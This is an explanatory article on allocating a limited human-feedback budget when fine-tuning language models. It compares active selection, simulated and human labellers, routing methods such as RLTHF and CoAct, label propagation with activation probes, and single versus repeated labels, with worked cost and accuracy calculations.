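# Allocating a limited budget of human feedback when fine-tuning language models

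## Preference labels and the budget problem

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Training on a large body of text makes a model good at predicting what comes next but not at answering, so developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on human judgements of its outputs. The best-known version of this fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

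Most of these judgements are comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one; that choice is a preference label. Labelling takes time and money. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where a single label may require expert knowledge and careful judgement. Every project therefore has a label budget, which is the number of labels it can collect or the money it can spend on them.

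The process became popular through OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Earlier researchers had used the same method to summarise texts and to continue them in a given style; the InstructGPT team applied it to a much broader range of tasks. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked alternative responses to some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards responses with higher scores. The model being adjusted is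 called the policy.

### One prompt, two responses, one label

Suppose the prompt asks the policy to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue, and the policy writes two responses. Response A describes sunlight bouncing around in the air, with blue bouncing the most. Response B is a correct paragraph on Rayleigh scattering and the fourth power of the wavelength. A labeller picks A. The dataset gains one entry, which records the prompt, the two responses, and the fact that A won, but not why A won or by how much.

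To learn from such entries, a training method needs an assumption about how labels arise. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the probability that a labeller picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. With equal scores it is 0.5, and with A ahead by 3 it is about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, called the reward gap. Adding 10 to both scores leaves it unchanged, so labels on one prompt cannot show whether its responses are better than the responses to another prompt.

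The Bradley-Terry formula also treats disagreement between labellers as random noise around one shared score. If 27 labellers in 100 pick B, however, those 27 may want something different from an answer. Disagreement is common, and the labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That rate would correspond to a reward gap of roughly 1.6 if every pair had the same gap.

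### From labels to a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model after supervised fine-tuning, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each label, training minimises

loss = −log σ(rW − rL)

where W is the winning response, L is the losing one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Take a reward model that already scores A one point above B. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, it is 1.31, and the resulting push on the reward gap is 2.7 times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). Labels that contradict the model's scores therefore move it most. The difficulty for anyone choosing what to label is that the contradiction only shows up after paying for the label.

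Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new responses without further human labelling. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update, makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it was after supervised fine-tuning. This penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those that labellers compared. If optimization goes too far, scores keep rising while people like the responses less, a failure known as over-optimization.

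### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and q(y) for the probability under the reference model. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form: p(y) is proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

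r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is expensive to compute, but both responses share a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log(p(W)/q(W)) − β log(p(L)/q(L)) )

The implicit reward, β log(p(y)/q(y)), measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. In the sky example, the policy and reference start out identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some updates, the policy has tripled A's probability and halved B's. The implicit rewards are then 0.11 and −0.07, the gap is 0.18, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.54, and the loss has fallen to 0.61.

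Each DPO update raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a larger weight when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO is now a common recipe; Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), for instance, use it throughout *Human or Synthetic?*. DPO is convenient for budgeting because the policy is also a reward model, so a developer can compute reward gaps for pairs nobody has labelled, although these gaps are all zero before the first update.

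### What there is to decide

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) state the budget problem in its simplest form. A developer has a pool of n items, each a prompt with two responses, and may send B of them to labellers. The developer then trains the policy on the labels. The aim is to choose the B items that yield the best policy, measured for example by win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to another model's. If labels differ in price, the limit applies to their total cost instead of their number. Banerjee and colleagues put a human-labelled example at $1.30 and a fully synthetic one at one or two cents.

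A developer cannot find the best set of items to label by trial and error, because there are more than 10^1400 ways to pick 1,000 items from 10,000, and testing even one of them uses up the budget. The developer also cannot judge the value of each item separately, because it depends on which labels the developer already has. For example, a second comparison on a nearly identical prompt adds little.

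Allocating a feedback budget involves several smaller decisions. A project with 1,000 labels must decide whether they will come from crowdworkers, specialists, a language model, or some mixture. It can label 1,000 pairs once, or 333 pairs three times and take the majority. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) describe the tradeoff in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*: plentiful but noisy labels can make the policy worse, while clean labels may be too few to improve it. The project must also choose the prompts and which pairs of responses to compare, since eight candidate responses to one prompt already make 28 pairs. It can collect all its labels at once or in rounds, which allow it to use on-policy responses, meaning responses written by the current version of the policy. It must also decide which people to ask, because the policy will learn their preferences.

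The InstructGPT team made most of these choices by rules fixed in advance. It chose contractors with a screening test and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the data as separate examples, so 36 pairs from one prompt are much less useful than 36 pairs from different prompts. Most comparisons used responses from the supervised model, with some from later policies. Ouyang and colleagues say the preferences used in training were mostly those of their labellers and researchers.

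These choices constrain one another, as Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey that treats preference data as the output of a pipeline. A labeller can only rank responses that some model has written, so careful labelling cannot make up for poor candidates.

### Active selection and random sampling

Active selection uses the current model to decide which items to label next. The version that Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) built for DPO, in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, runs as follows:

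1. Draw a batch of prompts at random and have the current policy write two responses to each.
2. Compute an acquisition score for every pair, the number that ranks unlabelled items.
3. Keep the pairs with the highest scores.
4. Send those pairs to the labeller.
5. Retrain the policy on all labels gathered so far, and start again until the budget is gone.

In a Reddit summarisation task, each round started with 2,048 prompts and ended with 128 labels, all from GPT-4. One acquisition score was the absolute gap between the two implicit rewards, so the policy's most confident rankings went to the labeller first. These rankings were prioritised because the DPO update makes a large correction when a confident ranking is wrong. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* starts from the opposite intuition, that near-ties are the informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous.

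*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses another form of the loop, which keeps every prompt and selects only which pair of responses to label. Thirty language models each answer the prompt, giving 435 possible pairs. A reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty picks one pair, and another language model labels it. Each batch of labels updates the reward model, and the policy trains on the finished dataset.

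Random sampling is the baseline for all such methods. It draws the same number of items uniformly from the same pool, with everything else unchanged. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes this comparison cleanly. In every round, both rules select from candidate pairs generated in the same way, under the same label budget, and the same kind of automated judge labels the selected pairs. If the active method also had better prompts or fresher responses, the result would be weak evidence about the acquisition score.

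Das and colleagues note that most practical RLHF systems pick prompts uniformly at random, so active selection is worth using only if its benefits justify the extra work. In the Reddit experiment, active selection required generating 4,096 responses per round to find 128 pairs, while random sampling needs only 256 responses. Random sampling also has the advantage that its labels reflect the mixture of prompts in the pool. An acquisition score shifts that mixture, and not always for the better. For example, a score that favours uncertainty can also favour garbled prompts, for which no labeller could say which response is better.

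### Simulated labellers

In most experiments on these questions, a language model rather than a person reads the two responses and gives the preference label, largely for practical reasons. Muldrew and colleagues compared four selection rules on two tasks with nine random seeds each, and no existing set of human labels could cover the new responses that the policy kept writing. Melikidze and colleagues say they wanted to make controlled comparisons at scale, not to replace human judgement.

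The best-known test of the substitution is *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023). Their pool of 13 simulated labellers agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, against 66% for one more crowdworker. Agreement was a poor guide to realism, though. A single GPT-4 prompt matched people more often than the pool did, but it was far more consistent than they are, and policies trained on its labels did not show the over-optimization seen with human labels. The effect reappeared in simulation once the labels came from the varied pool and the researchers flipped a quarter of them at random. With that noise added, eleven systems ranked almost the same in simulation as with people (a rank correlation of 0.98). Those systems were training methods and finished models, not rules for choosing what to label, so the result does not show that rankings of selection rules carry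 over to people.

They may not, because active selection picks unusual items on purpose, and a labeller's average agreement with people may not hold on those items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models and people sorted texts into categories, and agreement between the models and the people fell sharply on texts that had divided the people. The task was text classification, not preference labelling, but an acquisition score that favours ambiguous pairs would give a simulated labeller similarly divisive items.

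A simulated labeller also matches some people's preferences better than others'. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at 2,885 comparisons on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two screened experts did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. On a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the same dataset, three language-model judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points on the items where swapping the order of the responses did not change their verdict. Song also lists model judges' biases toward longer responses, whichever response comes first, and text from their own model family.

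These tendencies are most damaging when one model both labels the training pairs and judges the finished policy, as GPT-4 did for Muldrew and colleagues. A selection rule can then score better because the policy learns GPT-4's preferences faster, whether or not people share them. Banerjee and colleagues used different models for labeling and judging, and checked the final judge against two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with each author between 66% and 78% of the time. The two authors agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons.

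## Dividing the labelling between people and AI models

One preference label from a person costs roughly as much as 65 to 130 from a language model, so a project rarely gets to compare equal numbers of them.

### What a label costs

The human price of $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues use comes from a project described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers try to provoke an AI assistant into harmful replies. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, which works out to about $1.55 for each of the roughly 39,000 samples in the paper, or about $1.30 for each of the 45,000 in the public dataset. Banerjee and colleagues took the lower figure, which covers only the labellers' pay.

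A sample in that dataset is a whole conversation, which is a larger unit than a preference label. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 for each. The worker had to think up an attack, write every message, and choose the more harmful of two responses after each turn. A four-turn conversation therefore produced four comparisons at 38 to 48 cents each, including the work of writing the prompts.

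Other estimates vary widely. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts a human-labelled example at $0.50 to $1.00 and one labelled by a language model at $0.001 to $0.01. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. Simpler judgements cost less from both people and models. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of detecting hate speech on TikTok, a full set of human labels cost $316 and the same number from a language model cost $4.

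The synthetic price is easier to check, because Banerjee and colleagues calculated it by counting the tokens their models read and wrote and multiplying them by the public rates of Groq, a company that hosts open models. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and two candidate responses for each, and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, chose between the candidates. For about 105,000 helpfulness pairs, the writing cost $16 and the judging cost $1,053, or 1.02 cents per pair in total. Summaries cost 1.94 cents per pair.

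Judging accounts for most of the cost because Qwen-3-32B judged every pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and the majority vote set the label. A single vote would have matched the majority about 92% of the time on helpfulness, so a project that accepted single votes could get most of the same labels for about 0.03 cents each.

### The same money spent on each source

Banerjee and colleagues took the human labels for their comparison from existing datasets rather than hiring annotators, and charged each label to the budget at $1.30. For helpfulness they used HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), and SHP, a set of Reddit comments with preferences inferred from users' votes. For summarisation they used OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. They tested human and synthetic labels at budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400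 and $1,000, and also tested human labels at $13,000, enough for 10,000 labels. The smallest budget bought 76 human labels or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness labels.

The team trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) twice at each budget, with a different sample of data each time. Each trained model then responded to 2,048 test prompts. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared these responses with the ones people had preferred in the original dataset.

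Most of the improvement in helpfulness from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen, and for Olmo it fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at $1,000. Over the same step, the share of Olmo's responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the additional data contained no new information, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it.

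Human data did the reverse, helping little at small budgets and more at large ones. With up to $1,000 of human labels (769 labels), policies trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained models. At $13,000 they passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, scores from human data also rose late but never caught up with those from synthetic data. Llama reached 0.59 with $13,000 of human labels and 0.72 with synthetic ones.

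Qwen's summaries got worse before they got better. Its win rate was 0.41 before training, 0.33 after 76 human labels and 0.20 after 230. It was still below its starting point at 3,000 labels, with a win rate of 0.31, then reached 0.42 at 6,000 labels, which cost $7,800, and 0.53 at 12,000. The other two models could barely summarise before training, so they had little to lose. Qwen could already summarise, and a small dataset plausibly disturbed this skill without being large enough to replace it. A project that starts from a capable model may therefore make that model worse if it trains directly on its first few hundred labels.

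Banerjee and colleagues also tested mixtures of human and synthetic labels, and in nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better source alone. They spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human labels and the rest on synthetic ones. Synthetic labels are so cheap that the 95% split bought about 9,500 human labels and 64,000 synthetic helpfulness labels. Llama's summaries scored between 0.52 and 0.56 with a mixture, lower than with either source alone.

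### How much the judge and the datasets matter

Some features of this experiment favour the synthetic data, including the age of the human data. The TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and Anthropic's from 2022, while a much more recent model wrote the synthetic responses. Age matters because training begins with supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, so the policy copies their style as well as learning which response won. HelpSteer3, from 2025, is the newest of the human datasets and the one that caught up with the synthetic data. The experiment therefore compares datasets that differ in more than who or what labelled them.

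The judge is a more serious problem for summarisation than for helpfulness. Qwen-3-32B labelled the synthetic summaries according to written criteria, and gpt-oss-20b judged the policies using a longer version that repeated some of the wording. The people who labelled the TL;DR data never saw these criteria. The judge's version also included an instruction to mark down long or repetitive summaries. Policies trained on TL;DR wrote 213 tokens on average, against 92 for those trained on synthetic data. A second judge from another model family agreed with gpt-oss-20b on only 66% of summary comparisons, compared with 84% on helpfulness.

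On helpfulness, the policies trained on synthetic data beat those trained on HelpSteer3 with responses less than a third as long. Their shorter responses probably put them at a disadvantage, since language-model judges tend to prefer longer ones. The synthetic conversations imitated the format of Anthropic's dataset, which also supplied the test prompts. But the matching format is not enough to explain the result, because policies trained on Anthropic's own human labels did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3.

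The early lead of synthetic data probably holds despite these objections, since a policy can learn very little from 76 labels of any kind. The finding that human labels never catch up on summarisation is much weaker.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came closer to isolating the effect of who does the labelling. They started with a reward model and a pool of public preference pairs of uncertain quality, and compared ways of checking the labels before adding the pairs to the training data. Checking by language models alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while checking by people improved it by 2.3 points.

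These people could use search engines and language models and had written guidance for each comparison, but had to make the final decision themselves. In a separate test, people with the full set of tools added 3.2 points, while people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4. A quick human label was therefore only slightly better than a synthetic one in this setting. Liu and colleagues did not match the two sources on cost, and labels made with a search engine take longer and cost more.

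They also improved the synthetic labels cheaply by putting similar pairs with human labels into the language model's prompt as examples before it judged each pair. This added 0.9 points over language-model checking without examples, and each human label could serve as an example many times.

### Sending people only some of the comparisons

In routing, a project decides for each comparison whether a person or a model labels it, instead of splitting the budget between them in fixed shares. A good rule sends people the comparisons that the model would get wrong, but the project has to predict which ones those are without knowing the right answers.

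*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label every pair and then searches for mistakes in those labels. It trains a reward model on the labels and computes a reward gap for each pair, which is the labelled winner's reward minus the labelled loser's. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern of the other labels. A negative gap means the reward model scores the labelled loser higher, even though it was trained on that label.

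The method then sorts all pairs by this gap and finds where the curve bends sharply. Suppose the upper bend is at a gap of 2. Pairs above 2 keep their labels. Pairs below −2 have their labels reversed without any human check, because the reward model disagrees with these labels as strongly as it agrees with those above 2. People start labelling at −2 and work upwards. The next reward model is trained on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels with large gaps. Doubtful pairs are left out. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

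The human labels in this experiment came from HH-RLHF and TL;DR, but Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues altered some of them. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed the labels that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. Policies trained on the altered labels did somewhat better, so the change probably removed more errors than it added. It also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, which favours a method that relies on one.

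The table gives win rates against the model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels placed by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF used human labels for only 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR. It beat random routing by 5.6 points on one dataset and 2.5 on the other, and did better than using human labels throughout. Because the datasets are large, these small shares still amount to about 9,700 and 6,500 labels, which would cost around $12,600 and $8,500 at $1.30 each.

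It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the choice of pairs, because the random version differed from RLTHF in other ways too. It only replaced some GPT-4o labels with human ones, whereas RLTHF also repeated its human labels, left out doubtful pairs and had a reward model relabel everything. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues kept the targeted labels but dropped the repetition and filtering, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. The targeted labels therefore added almost nothing without the repetition and filtering, and nobody tested random labels with those same steps.

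The CoAct method (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, *COACT*, 2026) uses the consistency of the policy's answers to decide which response pairs might need outside labelling. It works on mathematics and physics problems, where responses end in a definite answer. The policy writes eight responses to each problem. The method then picks one with the most common answer as the provisional winner and one with the least common answer as the loser. If at least four of the eight responses agree (five for physics), the method can accept this label. Otherwise, the pair becomes a candidate for outside labelling.

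Selecting the least consistent pairs misses problems on which the policy keeps making the same mistake. CoAct therefore uses only half of its 300 labels per round on those pairs. It uses the other half on consistent pairs whose problems are unlike any the policy is known to have solved, judging by the model's internal representation of the problem. By the fourth round, 83% to 87% of the provisional labels chosen in this second way were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when CoAct instead picked the least consistent pairs from the same group.

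The outside labeller was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, so no people took part. After four rounds, Llama3-8B solved 43.6% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 34.6% when the pairs for GPT-5 were chosen at random. It solved 14.5% of harder competition problems, compared with 12.1% under random selection, and 16.0% of physics problems, compared with 9.6%, though the physics test had only 156 questions.

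As with RLTHF, most of this gain came from parts of the method other than the selection rule. CoAct also trained on the policy's own labels and on new problems that the policy wrote, while the random version used only GPT-5's labels. Without those additions, CoAct's selection rule gained about two points over random sampling on GSM8K (36.4%), nothing on the competition problems (12.0%) and about four points on physics (13.5%).

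### Why routing can work when mixing does not

A result from the CoAct paper helps explain the difference. If a labeller makes random errors with probability ε, each label carries at most (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as a clean one. This factor is 0.81 at an error rate of 5%, 0.36 at 20%, and 0.01 at 45%.

Suppose a model mislabels 5% of the 8,000 easy pairs in a pool and 45% of the 2,000 hard pairs. By the formula, its labels are worth at most 6,500 clean ones, nearly all from the easy pairs. If people correctly label 1,000 pairs chosen at random, about 800 will be easy pairs that the model mostly had right, and this maximum rises by about 350. If they label only hard pairs, it rises by 990.

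The calculation also fits the small benefit of random routing in the RLTHF experiment. GPT-4o labelled about three quarters of HH-RLHF pairs correctly, so about the same share of randomly placed human labels just matched its own. Replacing 6% of the labels at random would correct only about 1.5% of all labels.

In Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures, human labels could not correct wrong synthetic ones because the two kinds of label belonged to different prompts and responses. The policy also had to imitate winning responses in two different styles. In a routing experiment, by contrast, people and the model label the same pool, so each human label either confirms or corrects the one the model would have given.

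The formula overestimates the value of labels from language models because their errors are not random. If a model is biased towards longer responses, its mistakes will consistently favour them. The policy then learns this bias as if it were a real preference, and more labels from the same model strengthen the bias.

### Spreading a few human labels over many pairs

A project with only a few hundred human labels can train a small classifier on them and use it to label everything else. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) does this with a linear probe. When a language model processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers.

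To train the probe, Galatolo and Beloucif ran each response from up to 500 labelled pairs through the language model with its prompt. They recorded the activations at the last token from three layers around the middle of the model, and fitted the probe's weights so that winning responses scored higher than losing ones. They then used the probe to score both responses in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

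On HH-RLHF, the probe matched the original human labels 58% to 62% of the time. That is low, but the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Language models of up to 14 billion parameters did no better than chance on this dataset when asked directly which response was better. Their activations apparently contain information about people's preferences that their answers do not reflect.

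Galatolo and Beloucif then compared two ways of using 500 labels. One policy trained on them directly with DPO, and the other trained on 50,000 labels from the probe. Another language model judged the results. The probe's labels did better for four of five models, by a wide margin for the largest (47% wins to 29%) and by almost nothing for one of the others (38.0% to 37.6%). With 1,000 original labels, direct training did better for one model, and with 2,500 it did better for all five. Label propagation is therefore useful for projects that can afford no more than about 1,000 human labels, which would cost about $1,300 at Banerjee and colleagues' price.

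The results depend heavily on the training method. DPO tends to overfit to the probe's mistakes. With label smoothing, which makes DPO treat every label as possibly wrong, the smallest model lost 33% of comparisons against a model trained on 50,000 original labels, down from 63%. IPO, a variant of DPO, had some even better results, but they are weak evidence that the probe's labels are good. In a small test with four human judges, one policy trained with IPO on the probe's labels won 76% of comparisons against a policy trained on 50,000 original labels. But on the other two datasets, IPO with the probe's labels lost to IPO with random labels for every model.

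### When human labels are worth the price

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares people and language models on a related task, estimating a group's average judgement. One person's answer has an expected squared error of V, the variance of answers within the group. A model's error is its squared bias plus its own variance, so the model is the better choice when that sum is below V. Averaging the answers of k people reduces their error to V/k, so people become more accurate than the model once k is large enough. In the paper's experiments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five human labels.

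Asking the model more often reduces its variance but not its bias. This would also explain why synthetic data levels off while human data keeps improving. Human labels are therefore the better choice for projects that can afford thousands of them or whose language model has a large bias.

A large bias is most likely when a project serves people whose preferences differ from those the model learned in training. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. They found that the average activations for preferred and rejected responses were clearly different in models that had not been fine-tuned, but that the difference was much smaller or absent in the fine-tuned versions. This suggests that the usual fine-tuning makes a model a worse judge for these groups. A company with its own rules for style or compliance may have the same problem.

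Human labels are also worth more if the labellers have the time and tools to check facts, or if a routing rule can find the comparisons the model gets wrong. Even a project that relies on synthetic labels needs some human labels to measure how often the model is wrong. RLTHF has people check a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, taken from the pairs where GPT-4o's labels look most reliable. If people disagree with many of those labels, the instructions to the model need rewriting before the project pays for more.

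## Trading the number of labels against their quality

Some labels will be wrong no matter who gives them. A project can make up for this by collecting more labels or by paying more for each one. In the simplest case, it can afford 3,000 labels and must choose between labelling 3,000 pairs once each and labelling 1,000 pairs three times each and keeping the majority vote for each pair.

### One label per pair or three

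Suppose every pair has a better response, and each labeller independently picks it with probability p. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label is 2p − 1. Over n labels, this signal adds up to n(2p − 1), while the random variation grows only with √n, so their ratio is about √n × (2p − 1). About n(2p − 1)² perfect labels would give the same ratio, so one label is worth about (2p − 1)² perfect ones. The routing calculation in the previous section used the same factor.

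Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive this factor for DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. They prove that the policy's error is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (2p − 1), where d is the number of parameters in the policy. If 2p − 1 halves, keeping the same limit takes four times as many labels. The factor is a rule of thumb, because the proof gives only an upper limit on the error and covers a simplified policy and a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate.

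If each label is right with probability p = 0.7, it is worth (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 of a perfect label, so 3,000 single labels are worth 480 perfect ones. A majority vote of three labels is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, which makes each vote worth 0.568², or about 0.323. The same 3,000 labels grouped into 1,000 votes are therefore worth about 323 perfect labels, and using them singly is worth almost 50% more.

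This result holds for every value of p as long as the pairs are free. Voting helps most when labellers are barely better than chance, but even then a majority vote of three labels is worth at most 2.25 single labels and costs as much as three.

Preparing a pair often costs money too, because someone may have to write the prompt, or an expert may have to read it and prepare the facts that labellers need. If this fixed cost is c times the price of a label, a pair costs 1 + c with one label and 3 + c with three. With p = 0.7, the two plans give equal value when 0.16 / (1 + c) = 0.323 / (3 + c), which makes c about 0.97. Collecting three labels per pair is therefore better value once preparing a pair costs more than about one label. With labels at $1 and a fixed cost of $2 per pair, $6,000 buys 2,000 pairs with one label each, worth 320 units, or 1,200 pairs with three labels each, worth 387.

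The same calculation for other accuracies shows that good labellers rarely need a second opinion:

| Accuracy p | Worth of one label | Worth of a majority of three | Fixed cost above which triples win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.0 labels |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |

Buying the third label only when the first two disagree makes repetition cheaper. At p = 0.7, the first two disagree on 42% of pairs, so a majority vote takes 2.42 labels on average and is as accurate as when all three labels are always bought. The break-even fixed cost falls to 0.4 labels. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels in much this way for a dataset comparing responses by AI agents that may leak private information. They bought at least two labels for each training pair and more when there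 was no clear majority, an average of 2.47 per pair.

### Reading accuracy from agreement

A project cannot observe p directly, because nobody knows for certain which response is better, but it can observe how often two labellers agree. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Rearranging gives

(2p − 1)² = 2 × agreement − 1

so the agreement rate gives the worth of a label directly. The InstructGPT labellers' agreement of 72.6% implies a worth of 0.45 and an accuracy of about 0.84. The worked example with p = 0.7 corresponds to 58% agreement, so it is pessimistic for labellers like these.

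Agreement depends heavily on what people compare. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs written by two different language models, which would make each label worth about 0.6. Tamber and colleagues report 78.1% agreement on which response handled private information better. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports agreement barely above chance on pairs of stories, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Frontier models wrote both stories in each pair, and the pairs were closely matched. If this is typical, labels on creative writing will lose value as models improve, because the differences between responses will shrink.

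A project can estimate agreement by having a few hundred pairs labelled twice. With 300 pairs and true agreement of 70%, the estimate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.05 in the worth of a label. That is precise enough to choose a row in the table. If pairs are cheap, the project can then spend the rest of the budget on labelling new pairs once each.

The formula assumes that labellers have only two options, but those in MultiPref, the dataset behind the earlier comparison of experts and crowdworkers, could also call a tie. Jha found that two experts labelling the same pair in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time, but they could disagree without picking opposite winners.

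### Experiments with repeated labels

The best fixed-budget tests come from image classification. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which about nine crowdworkers had marked the objects in each image. They fixed the budget at 35,000 labels, tried between one and seven labels per image, and found that the classifier did best with one. Experiments with simulated labellers on ImageNet, a larger image collection, gave the same result with a budget of 1.2 million labels.

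This result depends partly on how Khetan and colleagues trained the classifier. They first trained it on the raw labels and checked how often each labeller agreed with its predictions. They then retrained it, giving less weight to labellers who rarely agreed. In one simulation, only a fifth of the labellers knew the answers and the rest guessed. A standard method for combining labels, which cannot estimate labellers' reliability when each image has only one label, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Their method still did best with one label per image.

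Khetan and colleagues' proof that single labels are best covers only labellers who are right at least 82.5% of the time, which seems to contradict the table. The threshold comes from an error bound that penalises mistakes more steeply, using the fourth power of 2p − 1 for single labels instead of the square. In their experiments, single labels were still best at much lower accuracies.

Covering more items also worked better in a search-engine study, although the study did not involve repeating the same judgement. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) uses passages that a language model labelled as relevant to a query. With the total number of labels fixed, one relevant passage for every query gave better rankings than two, three or four passages for a fraction of the queries.

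There seems to be no published test of this kind with preference labels, although MultiPref would make one easy. It has four human labels for each of 10,461 pairs, and *ResponseRank* (2025) already uses one randomly chosen label per pair to imitate ordinary data collection. Training a second model on a third of the pairs, with three labels each, would complete the comparison.

Several teams have instead studied how to get more from repeated labels that a project already has. A majority vote treats a 2–1 result the same as a 3–0 result. At p = 0.7, however, a unanimous vote is right 93% of the time and a split vote only 70%, no better than a single label. Weighting each result by its reliability would raise the value of 1,000 triples from 323 to about 371, still below the 480 from single labels.

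Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combined such weights with an estimate of each labeller's reliability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref's human labels and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares its responses with GPT-4's. The win rate, corrected for response length, was 35.6% with ordinary DPO and 38.3% with their method. The weights alone reached 35.8%, so most of the gain came from estimating reliability.

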